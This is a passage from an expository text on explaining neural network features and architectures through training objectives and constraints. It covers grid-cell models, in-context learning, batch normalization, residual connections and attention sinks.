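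Explaining a feature by a network's training goal requires a comparison with other goals. Huth's lecture slides *Interpretability in Neuroscience* (2026) describe an argument that lacked this comparison. The better a language model predicts the next word, the better its activations predict recordings of people's brains, so some researchers inferred that the brain's language system has next-word prediction as its goal. Huth and Richard Antonello answered with a deliberately absurd alternative, that the brain's goal is to translate everything it hears into German. By the same reasoning, models that resemble an English-to-German translation system should predict the recordings well, and they did. So did models whose activations were good at predicting those of many other models. The three relationships had correlations between 0.77 and 0.87. Some representations are useful for many tasks, so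 finding one in both a brain and a network is weak evidence that they share a goal.

### How constraints make a system intelligible

Cao and Yamins argue more generally for this use of networks. They hold that people understand a system when they know how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. In an animal, many of these factors work from the top down, since what the animal has to do interacts with the limits set by evolution and development. In a network, the corresponding factors are the task, the data and the architecture. So someone who knows that a narrow layer produces round fields and a wide layer produces oriented ones understands something about the network, even without a simple description of how it labels a photograph.

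Their case for applying such findings to brains depends on the difficulty of the task. Many mechanisms can solve an easy problem, so two systems that solve it may have little in common. The XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched are consistent with this, since they contained many perfect circuits. Few mechanisms can solve a hard problem, so a network and a brain that both solve it are more likely to work in similar ways.

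However, Lindsey's experiment shows that sharing a task does not guarantee learning the same features. His networks all learned to label the same photographs, but their early filters differed with the width of one layer. The constraints must match too, and researchers know only some of the constraints on brains. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that current AI models may explain less about brains because their training lacks evolutionary constraints.

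Cao and Yamins offer constraints in addition to mechanisms, and have proposed a standard for mechanistic models called 3M++, which *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes. Under this standard, a model's internal structure has to correspond to the brain's mechanism at some level of abstraction, but need not be identical to the brain's structure. Cao and Yamins think deep convolutional networks meet this standard as models of the primate visual pathway.

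### Predicting a language model's errors

Interpretive explanations can also account for a network's mistakes. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would be more accurate when the task is common on the internet and when the correct answer and, to a lesser extent, the input are likely pieces of text. They expected these effects even on tasks with only one right answer, where the answer's probability as a piece of text should not matter.

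A simple cipher shows why. Someone shifts every letter of a sentence along the alphabet, and the model has to shift them back. According to Bayes' rule,

P(sentence | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | sentence) · P(sentence)

An exact decoder makes the first factor zero for every wrong sentence, so it doesn't matter how common those sentences are. An imperfect decoder leaves the first factor above zero for some wrong sentences. If this factor is twice as large for the right sentence as for a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as common in ordinary text, the product is five times as large for the wrong sentence.

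McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 had these accuracies:

| Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21% | 11% |

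In one example, the model correctly decoded a sentence about something not planned from the beginning when its letters were shifted by 13 places, a shift over 100 times as common online as 12. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer was fluent English, as expected if the probability of the text had affected the answer more than the decoding did. In another example, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it could not multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

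These tests confirmed predictions the team had derived from the objective, which is better evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the errors. But McCoy and colleagues compared how finished models handled different inputs and did not train models on different objectives. They also left out the later stage of training, in which developers tune a model to follow instructions.

A 2024 follow-up tested o1, an OpenAI model also trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate when the answer was a likely string of text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. So the additional training had weakened the effect but not removed it. GPT-4 and o1 are far behind the models of late 2026, so their scores don't indicate what current systems can do.

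### Why learning from context appears and fades

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, with no change to its weights. Small networks sometimes acquire a general form of this ability early in training and lose it later, which is puzzling if training only improves them.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, sort earlier research on in-context learning into accounts of what strategies models use, when they use them and how they carry them out. They then ask why models learn these strategies. They call their approach normative, as neuroscientists do. It comes from rational analysis in cognitive science, which explains behaviour as the best response to the data that computational limits allow.

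In one of their tasks, the researchers create D urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. They train a network to predict the next colour in sequences of balls, each sequence drawn from a single urn. The network might memorise the D urns and infer which one the balls come from, or use a general rule based on how often each colour has appeared so far.

For example, suppose each training urn contains either 90 or 10 per cent red balls, and the rest are blue. A new urn yields 70 red balls and 30 blue. A memorising network gives the next ball a 90 per cent chance of being red, because the draws fit a 90 per cent urn far better than a 10 per cent one. The general rule gives about 70 per cent, which is a better prediction for the new urn, but memorising has the lower loss on the training urns.

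Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training tasks is for memorising. ΔK is a penalty for memorising's greater complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The constants γ and α set how fast evidence accumulates, and the constant β sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity.

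Early in training N is small, so the penalty outweighs the difference in loss and the network follows the general rule. As N grows, the lower loss of memorising outweighs the penalty, and the network's ability to generalise fades. Adding urns makes memorising more complex, so the switch comes later. The equation predicts that this delay grows faster than the number of urns, as it did in the networks.

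The team fitted the three constants to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs, then tested the equation under other conditions. In a task where networks had to infer a linear relationship from examples, the equation accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variance in their predictions. Widening some of the layers made networks memorise more, and the fitted complexity penalty fell accordingly.

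Wurgaft and colleagues had much less freedom to adjust their model than the foraging modellers who added a penalty for regret, because three constants had to fit many networks at different stages of training. Their complexity penalty is still partly an assumption, since a strategy that compresses well on an ordinary computer may not be easy for a neural network to implement. They also chose tasks in which two strategies account for nearly everything a network does.

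Strategies can also affect one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks trained on a task they could solve using either context or facts stored in their weights. The networks ended up using an unexpected mixture of the two. Before that, in-context learning appeared temporarily, apparently because the strategy that later replaced it had helped it develop. Comparing the loss and complexity of each strategy separately would miss this effect.

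### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. The cells are involved in path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

From 2018, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration develop units that resemble grid cells. This looked like an ideal interpretive explanation, because a network given only the task seemed to arrive at the brain's solution. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this explanation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training settings and outputs. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned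 to track position, with an average error below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres square, but few had any grid-like units.

Whether grid cells appeared depended on how a network had to represent its position in its output. They appeared when each output unit was most active at one spot and suppressed in a ring around it, though only with particular settings. Real place cells have no such ring. Grid cells did not appear when the units lacked the ring or when the network output coordinates. The width of the output pattern also determined the spacing of the lattice, so the modellers had in effect chosen the spacing themselves. Schaeffer and his colleagues concluded that the networks would probably never have led anyone to predict grid cells if biologists had not already discovered them.

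Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose theory was a main target, replied that it already predicted which outputs would produce grids, and released code in which networks developed square lattices without the suppressed ring. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that this code used a different architecture and randomly silenced half of the relevant units during training. When they reduced the silencing, the lattices disappeared but the networks tracked position as well as before. They added that Sorscher's theory concerns the output patterns, and that those patterns can produce grids in networks that receive no information about movement.

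In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) do not consider sensitivity to settings a fatal objection, since the brain might use the right ones. They take the unrealistic output patterns more seriously. They think the original explanation was incomplete, but that path integration is still part of the answer because of how grid cells are organised.

Grid cells come in modules, groups whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies a step further north, wherever the animal is. This makes it easy to update the animal's estimated position, but it is an inefficient way to store position alone, because if one cell can't distinguish two places, neither can the rest of the module.

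Dorrell and Whittington computed the best codes for position when neurons are scarce and firing rates cannot be negative. They varied two parts of the objective, namely whether the code had to support path integration, and whether it was judged by a linear measure or by a nonlinear one that rewards combinations of active cells:

| | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear measure | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
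| Nonlinear measure | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the last combination matches the brain, which has several modules. With more neurons than positions, place cells were best in every case. The critics' networks and the original ones are therefore both consistent with the view that path integration shapes the code only when the measure is right and neurons are scarce.

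The agreement is less independent than it looks. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules are the optimal solution, their own and a later one by Schaeffer and colleagues. Both use a measure that Dorrell's group proposed. Neither model reproduces the brain's other relevant cells, which respond to a combination of grid position and direction of movement.

### By-products

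In some of the trained networks, cells that respond to parallel bands across the room do the path integration, and the networks can still track position without the grid cells. The grid cells arise from the band cells because the required output pattern favours them. Someone who saw grid cells in a network that was good at path integration would naturally, but mistakenly, assume that they were there to do it.

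In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned that biologists too readily gave every trait a purpose of its own, and looked for another purpose when the first one failed. Their example was the basilica of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. This structure leaves tapering triangular surfaces between the arches whether or not anyone wants to decorate them, though mosaics fill them so neatly that the building might seem designed around them. McCoy and colleagues cite the warning and do not expect a language model's goals to explain all its properties.

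The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the builders could have filled the corners below the dome in other ways, so the shape they chose still needed a reason. Such arguments are hard to settle for a building or an animal because nobody can observe the alternatives, but researchers can train an alternative version of a network. Leavitt and Morcos did this by penalising class selectivity. Their networks did not need class selectivity, so its usefulness to the finished network cannot explain why ordinary training produces it. It may instead be left over from early training, when it does seem to help.

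## Explaining why an architecture is built as it is

Asking why a network has a particular architecture can mean asking what its designers intended. This meaning doesn't apply to what gradient descent learns, because gradient descent has no intentions. Someone who asks why image networks use convolution may want to know what its inventors were trying to achieve. They may instead want to know how convolution helps meet the training objective, such as by reaching a low loss with less data, or why engineers kept using it for decades when they could have replaced it.

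Why designers added a part, whether it serves the network's objective, and why engineers kept it are questions that can have different answers, and each needs its own evidence. The best evidence of designers' intentions is what they wrote, preferably before they knew the results. To find out whether a part serves the objective, researchers train networks with and without it. If the part helps, they still have to test the proposed reason by changing only the supposed cause and keeping the rest of the part the same. Whether a part survives depends on the alternatives engineers had. If they keep it for its benefit, they should drop it once something that needs less computation provides the same benefit. If they keep it anyway, hardware or habit is a more likely reason.

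### Convolution and shifted images

A convolutional layer applies one filter at every position, as the edge filter described earlier does. In one dimension, its output at position i is

y(i) = Σₖ w(k) x(i + k)

where x is the input and the w(k) are the filter's weights. Now shift the input s places to the right, so that x′(i) = x(i − s). The new output is

y′(i) = Σₖ w(k) x(i − s + k) = y(i − s)

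which is the old output shifted by s places. This property is shift equivariance. For example, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each number in a row from the next. From the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 it produces 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one place to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

The derivation works because w(k) is the same at every position. If each position i had its own weights wᵢ(k), the output at i after the shift would use wᵢ, while the output at i − s before it would use wᵢ₋ₛ. The two outputs could agree for every input only if those weights were equal. In a layer of weighted sums, sharing one filter is therefore the only way to guarantee equivariance. The guarantee can fail at the borders of an image, and in layers that skip positions it holds only for some shifts.

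Sharing also saves a great many weights. These are the numbers for connecting one 32 by 32 grid of activations to another, ignoring borders:

| Connections | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every position to every position | 1,048,576 |
| A 3 by 3 patch to each position, with separate filters | 9,216 |
| A 3 by 3 patch to each position, with one shared filter | 9 |

A fully connected layer could learn the same edge filter separately at each of 1,024 positions, but the weights for each position would learn only from what appears there. A shared filter learns from every position in every image, so it should need fewer examples.

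The inventors of convolutional networks intended this benefit. Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron, which he modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, already repeated the same detectors across the image. In the title of his paper, he gave the goal as pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position".

Researchers have since learned how much the constraint matters by relaxing it. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), vision transformers trained on about 1.3 million photographs were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size. After training on much larger collections, they equalled or beat the best existing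 networks on several benchmarks.

We would expect this if convolution mainly reduces the amount of training data a network needs. Dosovitskiy's team concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases", where inductive biases are the assumptions that designers build into a network. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) quotes this conclusion but adds that convolutional networks reached similar accuracy when trained with modern methods. Some of the transformers' apparent advantage therefore came from their training methods.

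Vision transformers also keep part of the constraint, because they process every patch with the same weights and take in the pixels within a patch together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed the grouping into patches by treating each pixel as a separate token. These networks did better than versions with patches, so image networks do not need built-in locality to work well.

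Designers also keep patches because they reduce computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 50,176 single pixels. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so it makes about 38,000 comparisons if the tokens are patches and 2.5 billion if they are pixels.

Outside photography, built-in symmetry can help even when data are plentiful. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact. Some were equivariant, meaning that the symmetries of the problem were built in. The others could match the equivariant networks' data efficiency if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples, but they did worse at every amount of computation tested. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), which models the small-scale motion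 that fluid simulations leave out, found equivariance most useful for small networks with little data.

The built-in assumption holds exactly for rigid bodies, which obey the same laws wherever they are, but only roughly for photographs, where the sky is usually at the top. This may be one reason relaxing the constraint did so little harm in image recognition once there was enough data.

### Stripes in the last layer

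Trained convolutional networks contain a visible trace of this mismatch. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of several common networks. The weights vary from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right, and the pattern is so regular that its discoverer first took it for a bug.

Most of these networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image and so discards information about position. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise remove. To test this, they trained a simple network that reliably developed stripes, then changed one thing at a time.

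Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs. Removing the pooling step made the stripes disappear, and AlexNet, which has no such step, has no stripes either. But the network without pooling also had 49 times as many weights in its final layer and overfitted its training images, so pooling was not the only difference.

Two other results fit the explanation less well. When the team tried a version of pooling that averages along each row and so keeps vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer, as expected, but clear stripes remained in an earlier one. The team also repeated the main tests on three well-known networks. Rotation turned the stripes in all three, but in VGG19 the stripes remained after the team removed pooling.

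The link between pooling and stripes is therefore strong but incomplete. A designer's choice about one part of a network changed what training produced in another, as in the narrow-layer experiment on early filters. Nobody chose the stripes, and Petrov and colleagues could not say whether they help or harm the network.

### The wrong reason for batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to speed up training. Networks usually process training examples in batches. For each unit, the method takes the values u across a batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and an offset β, which the network learns:

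û = γ (u − μ)/σ + β

Suppose a unit's values for three images are 2, 4 and 6. With γ = 1 and β = 0, they normalize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If training changes the earlier layers so that the values become 12, 16 and 20, the normalized values stay the same.

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed batch normalization to reduce "internal covariate shift". As the early layers of a network learn, the distribution of their outputs changes, so later layers have to keep adjusting to new inputs. Holding the mean and spread of those inputs steady should avoid this. The method worked, and the explanation became popular along with it. But *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) recounts an objection from Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that nobody had rigorously shown that reducing the shift caused the improvement.

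In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps because it keeps the inputs to later layers steady. They kept batch normalization but added random noise right after it, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers shift even more than in a network without batch normalization. If steady inputs were the source of the benefit, the noisy network should have lost it, but it trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and better than one with none.

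They then measured how much updates to earlier layers changed the gradient of a later one, which is closer to the problem Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind. By this measure, batch normalization might not reduce the shift at all.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient changes less during a step. This would help by allowing larger steps. Suppose the loss is 50a² + ½b², where a and b are two weights. The gradients are 100a and b, so a step of size η multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, a grows in magnitude, but if η is below 0.02, b shrinks by less than 2 per cent per step. If the first term were 5a² instead, η could be almost 0.2 and b could shrink about ten times as fast.

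Normalization might have such an effect because dividing by σ and multiplying by γ also scales the gradient passing back through the layer by roughly γ/σ. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a proof that batch normalization can considerably reduce the gradient in some situations, for instance when γ is smaller than σ. Santurkar and colleagues also found that other ways of normalizing activations smooth the loss as much or more, which fits their account.

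*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* instead attributes faster training to the separation of the weights' direction from their scale. Doubling all the weights into a unit doubles u, μ and σ, so (u − μ)/σ does not change. Only the direction of the weights affects this value, and γ sets the scale separately. This explanation and the one based on smoothness could both be right, since the separation may be one reason the loss is easier to descend.

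The designers' intention and the method's benefit are both documented, but the designers' explanation for the benefit failed when tested. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, concludes that the original motivation seems invalid but still recommends the method.

### Shortcut connections

Batch normalization helped engineers train networks with dozens of layers, but adding more layers could then increase the error. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that an ordinary 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on the images used to train it, as did a 34-layer network compared with an 18-layer one on a larger collection of photographs. Overfitting could not explain these results, because a network that has merely memorised its training images does well on them and badly on new ones.

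The 34-layer network should have been able to do at least as well as the 18-layer one. Its first 18 layers could copy the shallower network and the other 16 could each pass on their input unchanged, which would give exactly the same error. Weights that good therefore existed, but training failed to find them.

The solution was to add a shortcut around each small group of layers:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input to the group, F(x) is what its layers compute, and y is the output. If all the weights in F are zero, the group returns its input unchanged (y = x). The layers only have to learn a correction to their input, which is what the designers said they intended and why the network is called a "residual network", or ResNet. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points on new images. The shortcuts added no weights, so the improvement could not have come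 from a larger network.

A different explanation for the benefit comes from the derivative:

dy/dx = 1 + F′(x)

During training, the gradient is multiplied by one such derivative for each group as it passes back to the early layers. Suppose there are 20 groups and F′ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. Without shortcuts, the product is 10⁻²⁰, and the early layers would hardly learn. With shortcuts, each derivative is 1 + F′, and the added 1 keeps the gradient from vanishing. The product is then (1.1 × 0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.90.

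The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that vanishing gradients caused the trouble with deep networks. He, Zhang and colleagues thought this unlikely. Their ordinary networks used batch normalization, which kept the forward signals from vanishing, and they checked that the backward gradients had healthy sizes. They conjectured that very deep ordinary networks learn exponentially slowly for some other reason, which they did not identify.

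Many later writers give the explanation that the inventors doubted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Neural Image Deblurring* (2023) treats vanishing gradients and the failure of deeper networks as the same problem. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the failure to vanishing or exploding gradients. By contrast, *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) separates the two problems and notes that engineers had largely solved vanishing gradients by other means before residual networks appeared.

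*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) proposes that shortcuts help because they make a network less sensitive to small disturbances inside it. In its experiments with simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without shortcuts and by 1.5 with them. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the 44-layer network without shortcuts had to be trained with steps a tenth as large as those used for the others.

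Another account starts from the same derivative. For three groups with derivatives a, b and c, the product is

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc

Each term represents a route through the network that passes through some groups and skips the rest. If a, b and c are all 0.1, the routes through at most one group contribute 1.3 of the total of 1.331. The network therefore behaves at first much like a shallow one, which is easier to train. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a theory in which batch normalization strengthens this effect by making most groups contribute little at the start of training. If so, the two parts reinforce each other, and an experiment that removes only one of them will not measure what the other does alone.

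*Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes shortcuts as standard in virtually all modern architectures. Engineers did not need the right explanation to keep them, since anyone could see that deep networks trained better with them. But some recent language models have replaced the plain sum. When each layer simply adds its output to a running total, the total grows and each layer's share of it shrinks. In Attention Residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced, each layer instead receives a weighted average of earlier outputs:

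a = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

where v₀ is the original input, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the α's are positive weights that add up to 1. The network learns how to set them. With the ordinary shortcut, every earlier output has a weight of 1.

This design needs more memory because the computer has to keep the outputs of earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to group layers into blocks and store one sum per block. The 80-billion-parameter model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the weights in deep layers can become nearly equal, which defeats the purpose of having weights. Their variant, which weights the change each layer makes, beat both ordinary shortcuts and the earlier version in models of 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters.

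These designs keep direct routes from early layers to late ones but drop the plain sum. Their success suggests that the routes matter more than the exact formula y = x + F(x), and that the formula lasted so long partly because it adds almost no computation.

### Why language models attend to the first token

Some puzzling behaviour in language models also comes from a choice of formula. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which collects information from earlier tokens in its own way. For token i, a head gives every token j up to that point a score sᵢⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

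αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Each token has a vector called its value, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. The weights add up to 1 whatever the scores are.

In most language models, much of this weight goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, 78 per cent of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average.

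Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value is much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds very little. Suppose the first token's value is 0 and four other tokens have a value of 1. With equal weights of 0.2, the head outputs 0.8. With 0.96 on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others, the weights still add up to 1, but the head outputs only 0.04.

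*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) explains why this attention would be useful. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens. After many layers of averaging, the tokens' vectors become too similar to tell apart, and a small change to one word spreads to all the others. Heads that attend to the first token slow the mixing down. The problem should be worse in deeper models and with longer texts, so attention to the first token should be stronger in both cases.

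Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, a Google model, for instance replacing "greatest" with "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they removed the start marker. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with strong sinks rose with size, from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and these developed almost no sinks when the texts were shortest, at 128 tokens, but many when the texts were longer.

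The first test is weaker than it looks because removing the start marker from a model that was always trained with it gives the model input unlike its training data. In one of the paper's own small models, removing the marker eliminated the sink but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This increase shows that the trained model relies on the marker, but it doesn't explain why training produced the sink. The models trained from scratch are better evidence because they differed only in the length of their training texts.

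Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found evidence for a different purpose. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and varied which positions in a text counted towards the loss. About 42 to 46 per cent of heads had sinks when all positions up to 256, 1,024 or 4,096 counted. When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted, 13 per cent of heads had sinks, and the model predicted text just as well.

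Barbero's account implies that training only on long contexts should have made sinks more necessary. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing the attention weight that would otherwise go to distant ones. Their result counts against over-mixing as the main reason for sinks in these models, but it is consistent with the simpler idea, shared by both accounts, that a head needs some way to contribute nothing.

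In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that a softmax model sometimes needs an attention sink to perform a task. In the task he studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

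The model puts weight on the first token because softmax weights must add up to 1, even when the output should be zero. If the weight went to ordinary tokens, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the model could not then output their average when the trigger came. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task with no weight on the first token, by replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1.

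The theorem concerns an artificial task, but an attention head that Barbero and colleagues examined in Gemma 7B behaves similarly. It responds strongly after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker.

### Gates that let a head do nothing

If sinks exist because heads cannot output nothing, they should disappear when designers provide another way to do so. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, put a gate after each head's output:

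Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of the head, X is the current token's vector, W is a set of learned weights, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Gate values near 0 suppress the head's output, and values near 1 leave it nearly unchanged.

The team trained models with 15 billion parameters and compared more than 30 variants. The share of attention going to the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In one layer it fell from 83 to 4 per cent. The variants show which properties of the gate matter. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better:

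| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head, set by the current token | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Set by the current token but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate for each head but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Separate and set by the token, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly vanishes only if each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can come close to zero. A head would need exactly this kind of gate to switch itself off when it has nothing to contribute, so the pattern supports the explanation better than the main result alone.

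The table also shows that removing the sink is not the main reason gates improve predictions. The gate that never falls below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but brought nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. The shared gate brought 85 per cent of it while leaving 30 per cent of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's position between two of the head's computations. Both are plain weighted sums, so without a gate they are equivalent to a single weighted sum. Separating them with a gate lets the head compute more complicated functions.

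Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the gated and ungated models scored almost equally. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models beyond the length they were trained on, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test with 128,000 tokens, and the ungated one scored 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly when a model's context is extended, but do not claim to have explained the difference.

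Results from 2026 mostly confirm the effect. In Sun and colleagues' models, gates reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46 to 4.5 per cent without making predictions worse. Gates that ignored the current input again left most of the sinks in place. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied how a gate affects the patterns that sinks create across tokens. After adjusting for overall size, they found that the gate kept 74 per cent of the variation in the patterns most aligned with sinks and 95 per cent in those least aligned, so it weakens the sink's influence selectively.

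Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gates in models with about a million parameters. But changing the training objective without changing the architecture removed almost all of the sink, so they conclude that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. This is too simple, because Ran-Milo proves that the same objective requires a sink under softmax but not under another function. The architecture determines how a head can do nothing when the objective requires it to.

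Other designs meet the need without a gate. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) gave heads a "phantom" option that absorbs weight and adds nothing to the output. In models with 124 million parameters, the weight moved from the first token to the phantom. Loss improved less than in models with 10 million parameters, although the phantom absorbed more weight. The paper suggests that the larger models had already learned to use the first token much like a phantom option. If so, the sink is a good substitute for the phantom, and adding the phantom improves accuracy only a little.

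Capping the extreme activations that accompany sinks does harm when the model has no other way to do what those activations do. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) capped them at 100 in an ordinary model, and training failed. In a model with gates, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose only slightly.

Developers have adopted both kinds of replacement. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 use gated attention. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has a learned sink that is separate from the text.

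### Hardware, habit and stories fitted afterwards

Part of an architecture can remain because it suits the available hardware. AlexNet was divided between two graphics processors because one processor of the time did not have enough memory for the whole network. This led to an unplanned split between colour filters and the rest, and someone who knew only the finished network might have invented a purpose for it.

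Hardware and software also affect comparisons between convolution and attention. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* points out that vision transformers could use improvements engineers had already made for language models. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, later hardware optimisations widened the gap in favour of transformers. To separate the merits of a design from its fit with current chips, researchers need to compare networks at equal numbers of operations as well as at equal running times. A design that wins only on running time might lose its advantage on different chips.

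It is harder to measure how much of an architecture is due to habit. According to Sun and colleagues, the design of Meta's Llama models strongly influenced later open models, including Qwen and Mistral, so traits found in all of them may come from this shared ancestry. For example, attention sinks usually occur together with huge activations at the first token, and researchers suspected that the two depend on each other. But when Sun and colleagues added a second normalization step to each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with sinks barely changed. The two traits mostly occur together because so many models inherited the same arrangement of normalization steps.

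This weakens an argument that Barbero and colleagues use to motivate their work, which is that sinks must do something important because they are widespread and nobody designed them. Sinks could be a by-product, and the models that have them are not independent cases. The experiments with gates are a much better reason to believe that sinks have a function.

Many explanations of successful designs also come after the success, when it is easy to find a reason that fits. *Dive into Deep Learning* defends Ioffe and Szegedy by arguing that researchers publish thousands of equally vague claims every year. Ioffe and Szegedy's claim attracted criticism because their method became so popular. The claim was at least clear enough for Santurkar and colleagues to test, whereas most explanations of minor design choices are never tested.

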